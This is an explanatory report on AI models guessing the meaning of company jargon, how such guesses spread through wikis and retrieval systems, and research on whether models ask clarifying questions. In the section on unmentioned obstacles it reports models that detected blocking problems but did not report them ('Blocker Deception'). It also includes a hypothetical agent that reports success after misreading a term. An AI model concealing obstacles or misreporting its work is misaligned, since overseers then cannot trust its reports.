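AI could also make workplace language clearer by translating jargon into plain words. In Bullock and Bisbey's experiment, the plain version of the email was easier to process and left people more willing to ask questions. "EFT" is a public term that current models know, so a new employee could get a reliable explanation from a chatbot in seconds, without the embarrassment of asking a colleague. That may be especially useful to the younger workers who were least likely to ask.

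When the new employee asks the chatbot about "amber", the explanation is just as easy to read, and they cannot tell that this time the model was guessing. A few earlier correct explanations of public terms may even make the wrong one more believable.

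## How does an invented definition spread through an organisation's documents?

An invented definition spreads only if someone writes it down where other people, or a search system, will find it. A colleague who accepts a wrong definition of "amber" may act on it once and forget it. No published study appears to have followed an invented definition through a real organisation, so the evidence comes from workplace surveys, a few cases traced in public documents, and experiments on search systems.

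### From summary to search result

Suppose a colleague pastes the model's sentence about three amber clients into a slide for the quarterly review. The slide doesn't mention the model, and the notes stay in the sales team's folder. A few weeks later, someone in customer support builds a wiki page of client terms and bases an entry on the slide: "Amber: a client who is dissatisfied and may leave."

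The company's search software then splits the wiki's pages into passages and indexes them. When a new employee asks the company's AI assistant what "amber" means, the software looks for passages that resemble the question and finds the wiki entry, which is a close match. The search may well miss the onboarding page, as searches often missed the relevant definition in Wu and Xiao's contract tests. The assistant answers that amber clients are dissatisfied and links to the wiki page.

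Once someone has copied a model's guess into a wiki, a model that repeats it is reporting a source correctly rather than inventing a meaning. An employee who follows the link will find that the page supports the answer. The citation makes the definition look more reliable than the original guess, which had no source. Copying can also remove doubt, because a person writing a one-line wiki entry could easily leave out a "probably".

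### Four passages, one guess

The assistant may find the same definition in the original summary, the slide, the wiki page and an email that quotes the wiki. All four come from one guess, so they count as one piece of evidence, even though their agreement looks like strong support.

Some made-up numbers show how much it matters whether sources are independent. Suppose the definition "dissatisfied" is as likely to be right as wrong, and a source is three times as likely to give it if it is right as if it is wrong. One such source raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Each further independent source triples the odds, so four raise them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the other three copied the first, the probability stays at 75%.

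Copies of an invented definition are hard to recognise because people and models reword them, so software that removes exact duplicates would miss many. The dates may suggest which passage came first, but someone would still have to ask its author where the definition came from.

### When copies outnumber corrections

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such an error grows. Let m be the average number of other documents in which people or AI tools reuse each document that contains the wrong definition. Let c be the share of those new copies that somebody corrects before anyone reuses them. Each wrong document then produces m(1 − c) new wrong documents. Starting from one, the expected number of new copies in round n is:

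(m(1 − c))ⁿ

The error spreads when m(1 − c) is greater than 1 and fades when it is less than 1. If m is 1.5 and colleagues catch 20% of the errors, each wrong document produces 1.2 more. The tenth round then adds about six wrong documents, for a total of about 32. If colleagues catch 40%, each wrong document produces 0.9 more. The tenth round then adds about a third of a document on average, and the error reaches about ten documents in total before it dies out. When m is 1.5, the error fades if colleagues catch more than a third of the errors, so a modest change in how carefully people check can determine whether it spreads.

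These are averages, and luck matters a great deal when there are only one or two copies. If the number of uncorrected copies of each document follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, an error that starts in one document has about a 69% chance of dying out. Most invented definitions might therefore disappear even in a company where they spread on average.

Nobody has measured m or c for definitions, but research on programming gives a rough guide to c. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier research that found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Users overlooked it 39% of the time. If colleagues caught wrong definitions at the same rate as users caught these errors, 61%, m would have to be above about 2.6 for an error to spread. Colleagues may well catch a smaller share, because they can't test a definition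 the way programmers can test code by running it.

The share of errors that colleagues catch may also fall as models improve. Tuck School of Business, summarising a discussion of research on how people lose expertise when they rely on AI, reports that the danger is greatest when a system is inconsistent but mostly reliable, because people then tend to pass on its output without checking. A better model would make fewer wrong guesses, but if colleagues relaxed and caught 20% of errors instead of 40%, the remaining errors would multiply instead of fading.

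The model also treats all documents alike, which is its least realistic feature. An assistant might draw on a popular wiki page hundreds of times, while a private draft might never be reused. Catching an error before it reaches the wiki would therefore do much more good than the average value of c suggests.

### What workplace surveys have measured

The best-known figures concern workslop, a word that the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined in September 2025. MacLellan (2025) quotes their definition, in which they stress that such work looks good but does little to get a task done. BetterUp says it surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online in August and September 2025, but another of its pages gives 1,004 respondents, with nearly the same headline results.

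The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports that 41% of the workers had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that each incident took almost two hours to sort out. The researchers put the cost at $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. That total is correct only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would exceed $22 million a year.

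Even the smaller total may overstate the effect of AI. Boran (2026), in *The fight against AI workslop*, reports that workers would have needed only about 20 minutes less if the sender hadn't used AI, which would mean AI added roughly a sixth of the two hours. All these figures are based on people's own estimates, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in them, because its summary of the survey ends by presenting its coaching platform as the solution.

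A more basic problem with using the survey as evidence about invented definitions is that respondents could report only work they had recognised as poor. A person who read that Harlow was dissatisfied, and believed it, would have had nothing to report. The survey is therefore closer to a count of errors people caught than of errors that spread. It may also include clumsy work that no AI wrote, because recipients had to guess how the sender had produced it.

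In the survey, 40% of workslop came from coworkers and 18% went from staff up to their managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. BetterUp found that 54% of managers had received it, compared with 38.5% of employees who manage nobody. An invented definition that reaches a manager could spread to several teams, though respondents were not asked what they did with the text afterwards. The researchers, quoted by Gizmodo, write that the receiver has to "interpret, correct, or redo the work". Correcting the text would stop a wrong definition, but a receiver who has to interpret an unclear sentence may add their own guess to the model's.

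In June 2026, Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College used the term "knowledge decay" in *Harvard Business Review* for a process in which polished but faulty AI output builds up across teams and a company's shared information becomes less reliable. Holweg told an interviewer quoted in OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* that a business's processes deteriorate when this happens "at scale and in sequence". An invented definition passing from a summary to a wiki to an assistant's answer would be an example.

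The idea is plausible, but The Next Web notes that the article combines existing evidence without adding new data, and that no controlled study has tested the idea. The Next Web also cites reports from MIT and Goldman Sachs, which found that companies have gained little from AI, as support. But those reports concern financial returns and productivity, which could disappoint for many reasons other than bad documents.

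In a later survey of 2,400 workers in the United States, Britain and Europe, also reported by The Next Web, 29% admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, for example by ignoring guidelines or refusing training. This matters a little for definitions, because a rule that employees must check AI text works only if they follow it. But neither the surveys nor the *Harvard Business Review* article traced a definition from one document to another.

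### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

Researchers can trace copying more easily in scientific papers, which are public and dated. In November 2022, a Russian chemist drew attention to the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about wastewater. No such method exists, though the phrase sounds like a laboratory technique. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025).

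The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has been traced to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s, both printed in two columns, joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a very common method. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

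Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

This is good evidence that an accidental term can enter models and stay there, but weaker evidence that models spread it, because the researchers prompted them with the passages most likely to bring it out. The same mistranslation may also have occurred independently in some of the 22 papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested to Retraction Watch (2025) that a model may have picked up the phrase and reproduced it in machine-written text, which a network of fraudulent authors then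 plagiarised. Although the documents were public and dated, the investigators could not fully distinguish copying from repeated accidents.

Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing several problems that included nonstandard phrases. MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in a different paper. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a paper on bacterial cellulose. Its editor-in-chief explained it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and Magazinov ridiculed the idea that bacterial cellulose is a vegetative structure. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

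The editor had worked out a plausible meaning from the term's parts, much as a model does when it explains an unknown term. An employee who finds an odd phrase in an official document may do the same, and the phrase then has a definition as well as a history of use.

Removing the phrase from models is also difficult. Developers could filter it out of their training data, but Snoswell and colleagues note that this would remove articles exposing the mistake as well. A company would find it harder to correct "amber" in its files, because most uses of the word in the sales team's notes are correct, while almost any appearance of "vegetative electron microscopy" is suspicious.

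### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about "bixonimania", a made-up condition in which blue light from screens discolours the eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues that it was a hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

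By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to excessive exposure to blue light. Chatbots were less likely to mention it to people who only described their symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots suggested it only after ruling out more common conditions such as allergies.

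She mostly attributes the result to training data, but web search seems a likelier explanation for the earliest answers. They appeared very soon after the posts, and developers usually take longer to train and release a model. If so, the early spread resembles what happens with the company wiki, where a new page can affect an assistant's answers as soon as the search software indexes it.

People then copied the term too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research into the mechanism was under way. That sentence contains none of the jokes that showed the preprints were fake. The false disease also fitted a real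 result in the paper, because patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time.

Osmanovic Thunström says that this peer-reviewed citation made the disease look more real to the models. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe a test comparing the models' answers before and after the paper came out. The case also differs from most workplace errors because people invented the disease on purpose and planted it in several places.

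Correction took about two years. The preprint server removed both papers, and the journal *Cureus* retracted the study of dark circles in March 2026. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment that April. A company's wrong definition will never get that kind of publicity, but the company can edit its own wiki.

### A feature that became real

In the third case, a model did invent the false statement. Soundslice is a music service whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty was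 puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and found it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there.

ChatGPT could repeat the error to any number of users without it passing from document to document. A company's assistant could likewise give many employees the same wrong definition of "amber" before anyone wrote it down. Soundslice noticed the error only because users acted on it in a way that left evidence in its logs, whereas a misunderstanding about amber clients might leave no such evidence.

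Soundslice considered posting warnings but instead built the feature and changed its product text to advertise it. Willison (2025) comments that this was easier than persuading OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making the claim. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but uneasy about developing software in response to misinformation.

A wrong definition can become right in a similar way. If enough of the company comes to use "amber" for dissatisfied clients, the sales team may choose another word for contracts that are about to lapse. New documents would then be clear, but old ones would become misleading. Someone reading "Harlow is amber, call before month end" in an old note would think Harlow had been dissatisfied, when the note meant that its contract was about to lapse.

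### AI-written text in search collections

Researchers have most directly tested the last link in the route, from a stored page to a later answer. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and gave the articles back to the models as sources. The instruction for writing the articles was to expand the answer without changing it, much as an employee might turn a short summary into a wiki page.

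Researchers ran 1,528 simulations using versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 79.6% of them, the answers "collapsed", meaning all ten answers in a round were essentially the same. For questions that asked for a list, such as the best Twitch streamers, answers counted as collapsed if all ten named the same items. For other questions, they counted as collapsed if every pair the researchers compared were paraphrases of each other. The answers did not collapse when the researchers added no model-written articles.

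A single article could have a large effect. In one set of 101 questions about lists, about 3% had collapsed at the start. This rose to 22.8% when the researchers replaced one of the original pages with a model-written article, and to 28.7% when they replaced every page. The models cited their own articles more often than their number would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. If a company uses the same assistant to write its wiki and to answer questions, the assistant may therefore favour its own pages over the onboarding page.

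Chance partly determined which answer lasted. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time. In another simulation, the video game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and in none by the tenth round. If workplace definitions behave similarly, the version that lasts may be whichever one someone happened to publish first.

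The most realistic simulation added the articles to a collection and let search software choose what to retrieve. Collapse was a little less common in this simulation, at about 75% to 77% in the main comparison. The software retrieved the model-written articles more often than expected by chance, possibly because each one had started as an answer to the question. According to Druck and Smith, Wang and colleagues had simulated several models sharing one document database in 2025 and found that different models also came to resemble one another.

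These experiments measured whether answers became more alike, not whether they became false. The questions had no single correct answer. The researchers added no new human writing during the experiments, though doing so would probably have slowed the collapse. Both authors work at a search marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose sources. The result also depends on how much AI text a collection contains. Using an AI detector, Druck and Smith classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as at least partly AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. A company's files could have a very different share from these public web pages.

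Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how AI-written pages affect the accuracy of a model's answers. They took 1,000 questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each, and gradually added up to 20 AI-written pages. When two-thirds of the pages were AI-written, so were about 80% of the top ten search results and 82% to 87% of the pages the model cited. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

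The accuracy held up because the AI pages were good. Yu and colleagues had a model combine several of the original web pages into each new article, and 67% of the new articles were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. But agreement among such articles can mislead, because twenty articles made from the same ten pages look like twenty more sources even though they contain no new evidence. If the original pages had shared a mistake, many of the articles would probably have repeated it.

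In a second test, Yu and colleagues added AI-written pages with names and figures deliberately changed to plausible but wrong ones. By the end, these pages made up 19% of the top ten results from a standard keyword search. But the model rarely cited them, and accuracy fell by less than three points. A search that used a language model to rank pages kept almost all of them out of the top ten.

This is the most reassuring of the retrieval results, but it may not apply to "amber". The questions had public answers, so the models may have learned enough in training to avoid the false pages, and correct pages were available for many of the questions. The company's assistant has learned nothing in training that contradicts the wiki entry, and the one page that does may not be among the search results.

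## Will a model ask what a term means, and does asking help?

The wrong wiki entry for "amber" might never have existed if the model had responded to the manager's first request by asking what the sales team means by the word. For asking to help, a model has to notice that the term is unclear, say so instead of guessing, and then use the reply. A model can manage one step and fail at the next. In the "FZ" case, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the abbreviation as unknown but then drew a conclusion anyway, and it was wrong.

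For the best current models, using a definition is probably easier than noticing that a term is unexplained or asking what it means, at least in short texts. GPT-6 Astra applied the new definitions it was given almost perfectly in Wu and Xiao's tests. The evidence on noticing and asking is less encouraging.

### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how models judge whether a question is ambiguous with how they answer it. They took 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a public collection that marks which questions have more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each of three film versions. Ten models answered every question and, in a separate run, judged whether it was ambiguous. Su and Cardie then used GPT-5 Nano to record whether each answer contained a clarifying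 question or a refusal.

These were the results for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Ambiguous questions that led it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 |

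GPT-4o judged four-fifths of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only one in 200. Most models answered more than 95% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, which answered least often, still did so more than 80% of the time. No model asked for clarification on more than roughly 5% of the questions.

The title *Knowing but Not Showing* somewhat overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so if it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about most of the clear ones too. Across all ten models, overall accuracy at judging ambiguity (the average of the table's second and third columns) ranged from 51% to 62%, when guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous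 ones.

GPT-5 Nano's labels are also slightly inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to the ambiguous questions as answers, but only 91.7% as answers with no question or refusal, even though it found questions in just 0.3% and no refusals. Even if all the unexplained responses contained a question that GPT-5 Nano missed, fewer than one in twelve responses would have included one.

Giving models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them ask for clarification less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that a question has an answer, without checking whether it still has several readings. This matters for office work because someone who wants a summary supplies a text. The sales notes may seem to contain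 all the necessary context even though they don't define "amber".

When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to a missing scope much less often than people did, and to shared names more often. Su and Cardie use "scope" to mean which part or level of something a question is about, such as a whole war or a single battle. Local meanings often differ from everyday ones in scope, as with the firm's own criteria for a "qualified opportunity", so models may miss this kind of ambiguity in words like "amber".

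Asking should help more with jargon than with trivia, because a reply explaining "amber" would contain the missing fact. When a user answers "Which Annie?", the model learns which film the user means but still has to supply the cast. After the researchers rewrote the ambiguous questions so that each had one reading, GPT-4.1 still answered only 55.0% correctly without the passages.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are well behind current ones. (The paper mostly gives the two Claude models as version 3.5 but lists version 4.5 in one table.)

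### Newer models and longer tasks

Somewhat newer models also ask too few questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous programming requests and counted the questions they asked before writing any code. Nearly all of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason first made its code more likely to work but slightly reduced the number of questions it asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

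The most recent results come from agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as file search. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made six incomplete versions of each by blurring or removing part of the goal, the context or the rules. In one task, the full instructions specified which source to rely on for a sales report. One incomplete version only mentioned "available sources", and another also left out how to submit the report. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and tools.

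Agents with an unclear goal had a completion rate 57.2 percentage points lower than agents with full instructions. Agents with unclear context used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) without succeeding more often. Unclear rules lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73 points. This drop is partly due to the scoring, because Huang and colleagues held agents to rules that the instructions had left out. Still, agents in real companies can also break rules that no one told them.

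An undefined term can cause the same kind of failure as a missing rule. Suppose a manager tells an agent to offer a renewal discount to amber clients only. The agent takes "amber" to mean unhappy, picks out clients who have complained, sends them the offers and reports success. It never gets stuck, so it has little reason to ask what the term means.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate how much asking would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under full instructions. The estimated gain is the average, over all runs, of:

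C × (F − J)

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with full instructions. For example, if agents ask in 20% of runs, and those runs succeed 10% of the time without a reply but would succeed 80% of the time with full instructions, asking raises the overall success rate by 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. Extra questions add nothing in runs that would have succeeded anyway.

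By this estimate, asking would let agents finish much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the rule violations. This is probably because an agent asks when it cannot continue, and a missing rule doesn't stop it. If so, agents will ask about "FZ" more readily than about "amber".

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. The same model may therefore ask questions in one company product and guess in another.

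The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. Some tests with simulated users have the same weakness. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed details such as "black" or "leather" from half of its shopping tasks. If the agent asked for clarification on one of these tasks, it received the entire original request. This is a fair test of whether an agent knows when to ask, but a vague question got the agent the same information as a precise one. A busy sales colleague would answer only the question asked, if they answered at all.

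*LHAW* (2026) comes closer to office work. Its tasks include long business workflows with details removed, and its agents can question a simulated user. The researchers told the agents about this option in one line, "Use the ask_user tool to ask the user for any missing details", and let them decide whether they needed it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews this and similar work, and notes that models differed widely in how they asked and that the chance to ask recovers only part of the performance lost to missing information.

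### Obstacles that go unmentioned

A model can also notice a problem and not report it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Its summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the models had detected the problems but failed to report them.

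OpenAI also added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company can make a model's reports more honest without retraining the model. It also shows that newer models aren't automatically better at reporting what they lacked.

An abbreviation a model cannot interpret is an obstacle much like a missing file. Similar instructions might therefore make a model more likely to report "FZ" as unexplained, though they would probably help less with "amber".

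### Training a model to ask

Ordinary preference training tends to discourage questions. To a rater who judges only the first reply, a summary looks more helpful than "What does amber mean?", because the benefit of asking appears only after the user answers. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of guessing the meaning correctly, and a 95% chance of writing a correct summary once someone explains the word. Asking is then much better, unless the interruption is very disruptive.

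Developers can correct for this by letting the conversation continue and rewarding the question for what it achieves. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), software plays a user who knows things about a writing task that the assistant doesn't. The assistant may ask questions over several turns, and a question earns a reward if it draws out information the assistant didn't have. A question about the sales team's definition of "amber" would earn a reward, but "Would you like me to summarise these notes?" would not. To test the result, the researchers turn the full specification into a checklist, and a separate model scores the final text by the share of items it covers.

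*When and What to Ask* (2026) ties the reward more closely to what is missing. The researchers start with complete mathematics and medical questions, remove information from each, and write a rubric of the points a good conversation should recover. The model then talks to a simulated user. A judge model scores its final answer and records which points its questions covered. Conversations that cover most of the points become positive examples for training, and the failures show which points the model overlooked. The training data also includes questions with misleading claims inserted, so that the model also learns to challenge false statements.

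This kind of training seems to work on the tasks researchers have tried. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that its trained agents completed more tasks in shorter conversations, which suggests that a well-aimed question can save time overall. In *CLEAT* (2026), the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions before answering, a far higher rate than any in Su and Cardie's test. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. That is lower than its score on the vague ones, so it must have asked needlessly on at least 16% of the clear ones.

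A developer can instead reward abstention, using scoring like that of Kalai and colleagues. This makes the model less likely to give a wrong definition, but the user still doesn't learn what "amber" means. Su and Cardie argue for rewarding both asking and abstaining, along with any open acknowledgment that a request is incomplete.

It is unclear how well this training would carry over to jargon. A mathematics problem with a number removed is obviously incomplete, as is a request to buy "shoes" with no size, but "Harlow is amber, call before month end" looks complete. Developers could train models on texts more like this one by taking documents that redefine ordinary words, deleting the definitions and rewarding models for asking what the words mean. Wu and Xiao's made-up vocabularies would be a natural starting point, though they were built for testing.

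### What a user can do now

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change what they ask for. Related experiments support some of the usual advice, but no one appears to have tested any of it directly on workplace jargon.

The best-supported step is to add an instruction about missing information. OpenAI's Codex instructions reduced the number of obstacles the model left unmentioned, and a one-line caution reduced errors over made-up medical details by a third in the study by Omar and colleagues. For a set of notes, the instruction might tell the model to keep any undefined term in quotation marks and say that the notes don't explain it. This wording is untested and will probably help only some of the time.

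Instructions to refuse may have less effect. In Su and Cardie's runs with a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4.1 got 52.0% of the ambiguous questions right without passages, compared with 53.2% in the main test. So it must still have answered at least half of them.

A user can also ask whether the model knows a term before asking what it means. Models made far fewer errors on *PhantomBench* when asked whether a made-up term existed. For company jargon, it is safer to ask "Do you have a source for what this means here?" than "Does this exist?", because a real code name exists whether or not the model knows it. Nobody seems to have measured how models answer the first question.

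Asking a model to list unfamiliar terms before it writes a summary is reasonable, but the evidence for doing so is only indirect. Su and Cardie's models flagged many more ambiguous questions when they only had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, which is a reason to request the list separately. They also flagged many clear questions, so the list could be long. "Unfamiliar" is also the wrong word to use in the request, because the model would list "FZ" but skip "amber", which is a familiar word.

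It might work better to ask the model to list the important terms in the notes and, for each one, quote the sentence that defines it or write "not defined". The model then has to search the notes instead of judging which terms need explaining, which it does poorly when the words are familiar. "Amber" would get "not defined" because no line in the notes explains it. The user could easily catch an invented quotation by searching the notes for it. This request is also untested, and a model could still leave "amber" off the list because the word looks too ordinary to include.

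Finally, a user can require the model to mark its guesses. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants given vague queries, sorts responses by whether the assistant asked a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a problem. Stating an assumption suits a summary well because the reader gets the document without waiting and can see what to check. If the summary had said "Three clients are amber (assumed to mean dissatisfied; the notes don't say)", someone at the quarterly review would probably have corrected it. But a model can mark only the guesses it recognises as guesses, and confidence was no better than chance at revealing errors on redefined common words, so a lack of marks is not evidence that the definitions are right.

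### The cost of a question

A page of sales notes might contain a dozen local terms, and a manager who has to explain or look up each one may decide it would be quicker to read the notes. Needless questions also teach people to click past the useful ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for this problem, called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". OpenAI had found the behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, and counts it as a form of deception. Training that rewards every question could make the problem worse. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that one benchmark, HiL-Bench, therefore penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to ask.

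An agent working overnight may get nothing done until morning if it stops to ask what a term means. Asking makes sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending discount offers to clients. In a draft summary, the agent can usually assume a meaning and mark it as an assumption.

More awkwardly, the user may not know what the term means either. The manager who requested the summary works in another department, and wanted it partly because the notes were hard to follow. The earlier scoring example, where an error loses 3 points, can illustrate how much this matters, using made-up numbers. A model that guesses at "amber" averages −1.4 points. If it asks someone who knows the meaning, and uses the reply correctly 95% of the time, it averages 0.8 points, before any deduction for the interruption.

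A salesperson might have a 90% chance of knowing what the term means, and the manager a 10% chance. If those who don't know say so, and the model then leaves the term undefined, asking the salesperson is worth 0.72 points and asking the manager is worth 0.08. Even a small interruption would outweigh a gain of 0.08 points.

If the manager guesses instead of admitting ignorance, and is no better at guessing than the model, the average falls to about −1.2, nearly as bad as if the model had never asked. The result may be worse in practice, because the manager would have told the model that amber clients are dissatisfied, and the model would have no reason to mark the definition as an assumption. A good clarifying question would therefore mention who is likely to know, for example by suggesting that the manager check with the person who wrote the notes.

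## How much do glossaries and company documents help?

If the person who wrote the sales notes doesn't want to explain "amber" to every colleague who asks, the team could write the definition down once and have software pass it to the model. This works well when the model gets the right definition. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the source definition fixed most of the errors. But the software may not find the definition, or may find one that is out of date or belongs to another team.

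The simplest way to supply a definition is to put it in the prompt. The manager could paste "amber means that the contract lapses within 60 days" above the notes, but only if they already have the definition and realise that the model lacks it. A glossary lookup automates this step with software that spots terms in the question and adds their entries from a list to the prompt.

Retrieval searches ordinary documents, so nobody has to compile a list. In the basic version, which *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes, software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers called vectors. It then picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and the language model plays no part in the choice. A common measure of similarity is:

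similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's, and the result is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The formula gives no extra weight to a passage that defines "amber" over one that only uses it.

Companies can also attach definitions to the fields of a database. In an example from *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), a field named "asin" has the description "Amazon Standard Identification Number" and the exact name of the column that holds the data. The model reads the description, and other software uses the column name. A full set of such definitions is called a semantic layer. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), it also specifies how to calculate business figures and which tables a query may combine.

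### Looking up the jargon first

In *Golden-Retriever*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe an early system that looks up jargon before searching. They developed it with the data storage company Western Digital. When they asked an ordinary retrieval system about the "PUC architecture" of a memory chip, it read PUC as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". They argue that if a search starts from a misread question, checking the answer afterwards cannot fully correct the error.

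Golden-Retriever handles a question in five steps:

1. A language model lists the jargon and abbreviations in the question.
2. The model picks the question's context from a fixed list. "RAG", for example, means retrieval-augmented generation in AI but recombination-activating gene in genetics.
3. Ordinary code looks up each term in a jargon dictionary.
4. The code adds the context and the definitions to the question.
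5. The software searches the company's documents with this longer question, and the model answers from the passages it finds.

If the dictionary has no entry for a term, the user gets a message that the system cannot answer, with a suggestion to check the spelling or ask the knowledge base manager to add the term. In the "FZ" case, such a message would have been far more useful than a report that there was nothing to file.

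An and colleagues tested the system on 58 multiple-choice questions from training material for new engineers. These were the average numbers of correct answers:

| Model | No documents | Plain retrieval | Golden-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.2 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Shisa | 21.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |

Each question had two to four options, so guessing would get between 14 and 29 right, and the models without documents may have done little better. On one ten-question quiz, plain retrieval lowered Llama 3's score from 3.6 to 2.0, while Golden-Retriever raised it to 6.0. The gains are large, but the test was small. The jargon lookup may not account for all of the improvement, because Golden-Retriever also identifies the context and adds model-written summaries to the document collection to make it easier to search.

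In a second test, the researchers put random abbreviations into questions and asked the models to list them. Llama 3 found every abbreviation in 70% to 100% of the questions, depending on how many there were, but Shisa found the abbreviation in only 50% of the questions that had one. If a model left "amber" off its list, the system would never look it up.

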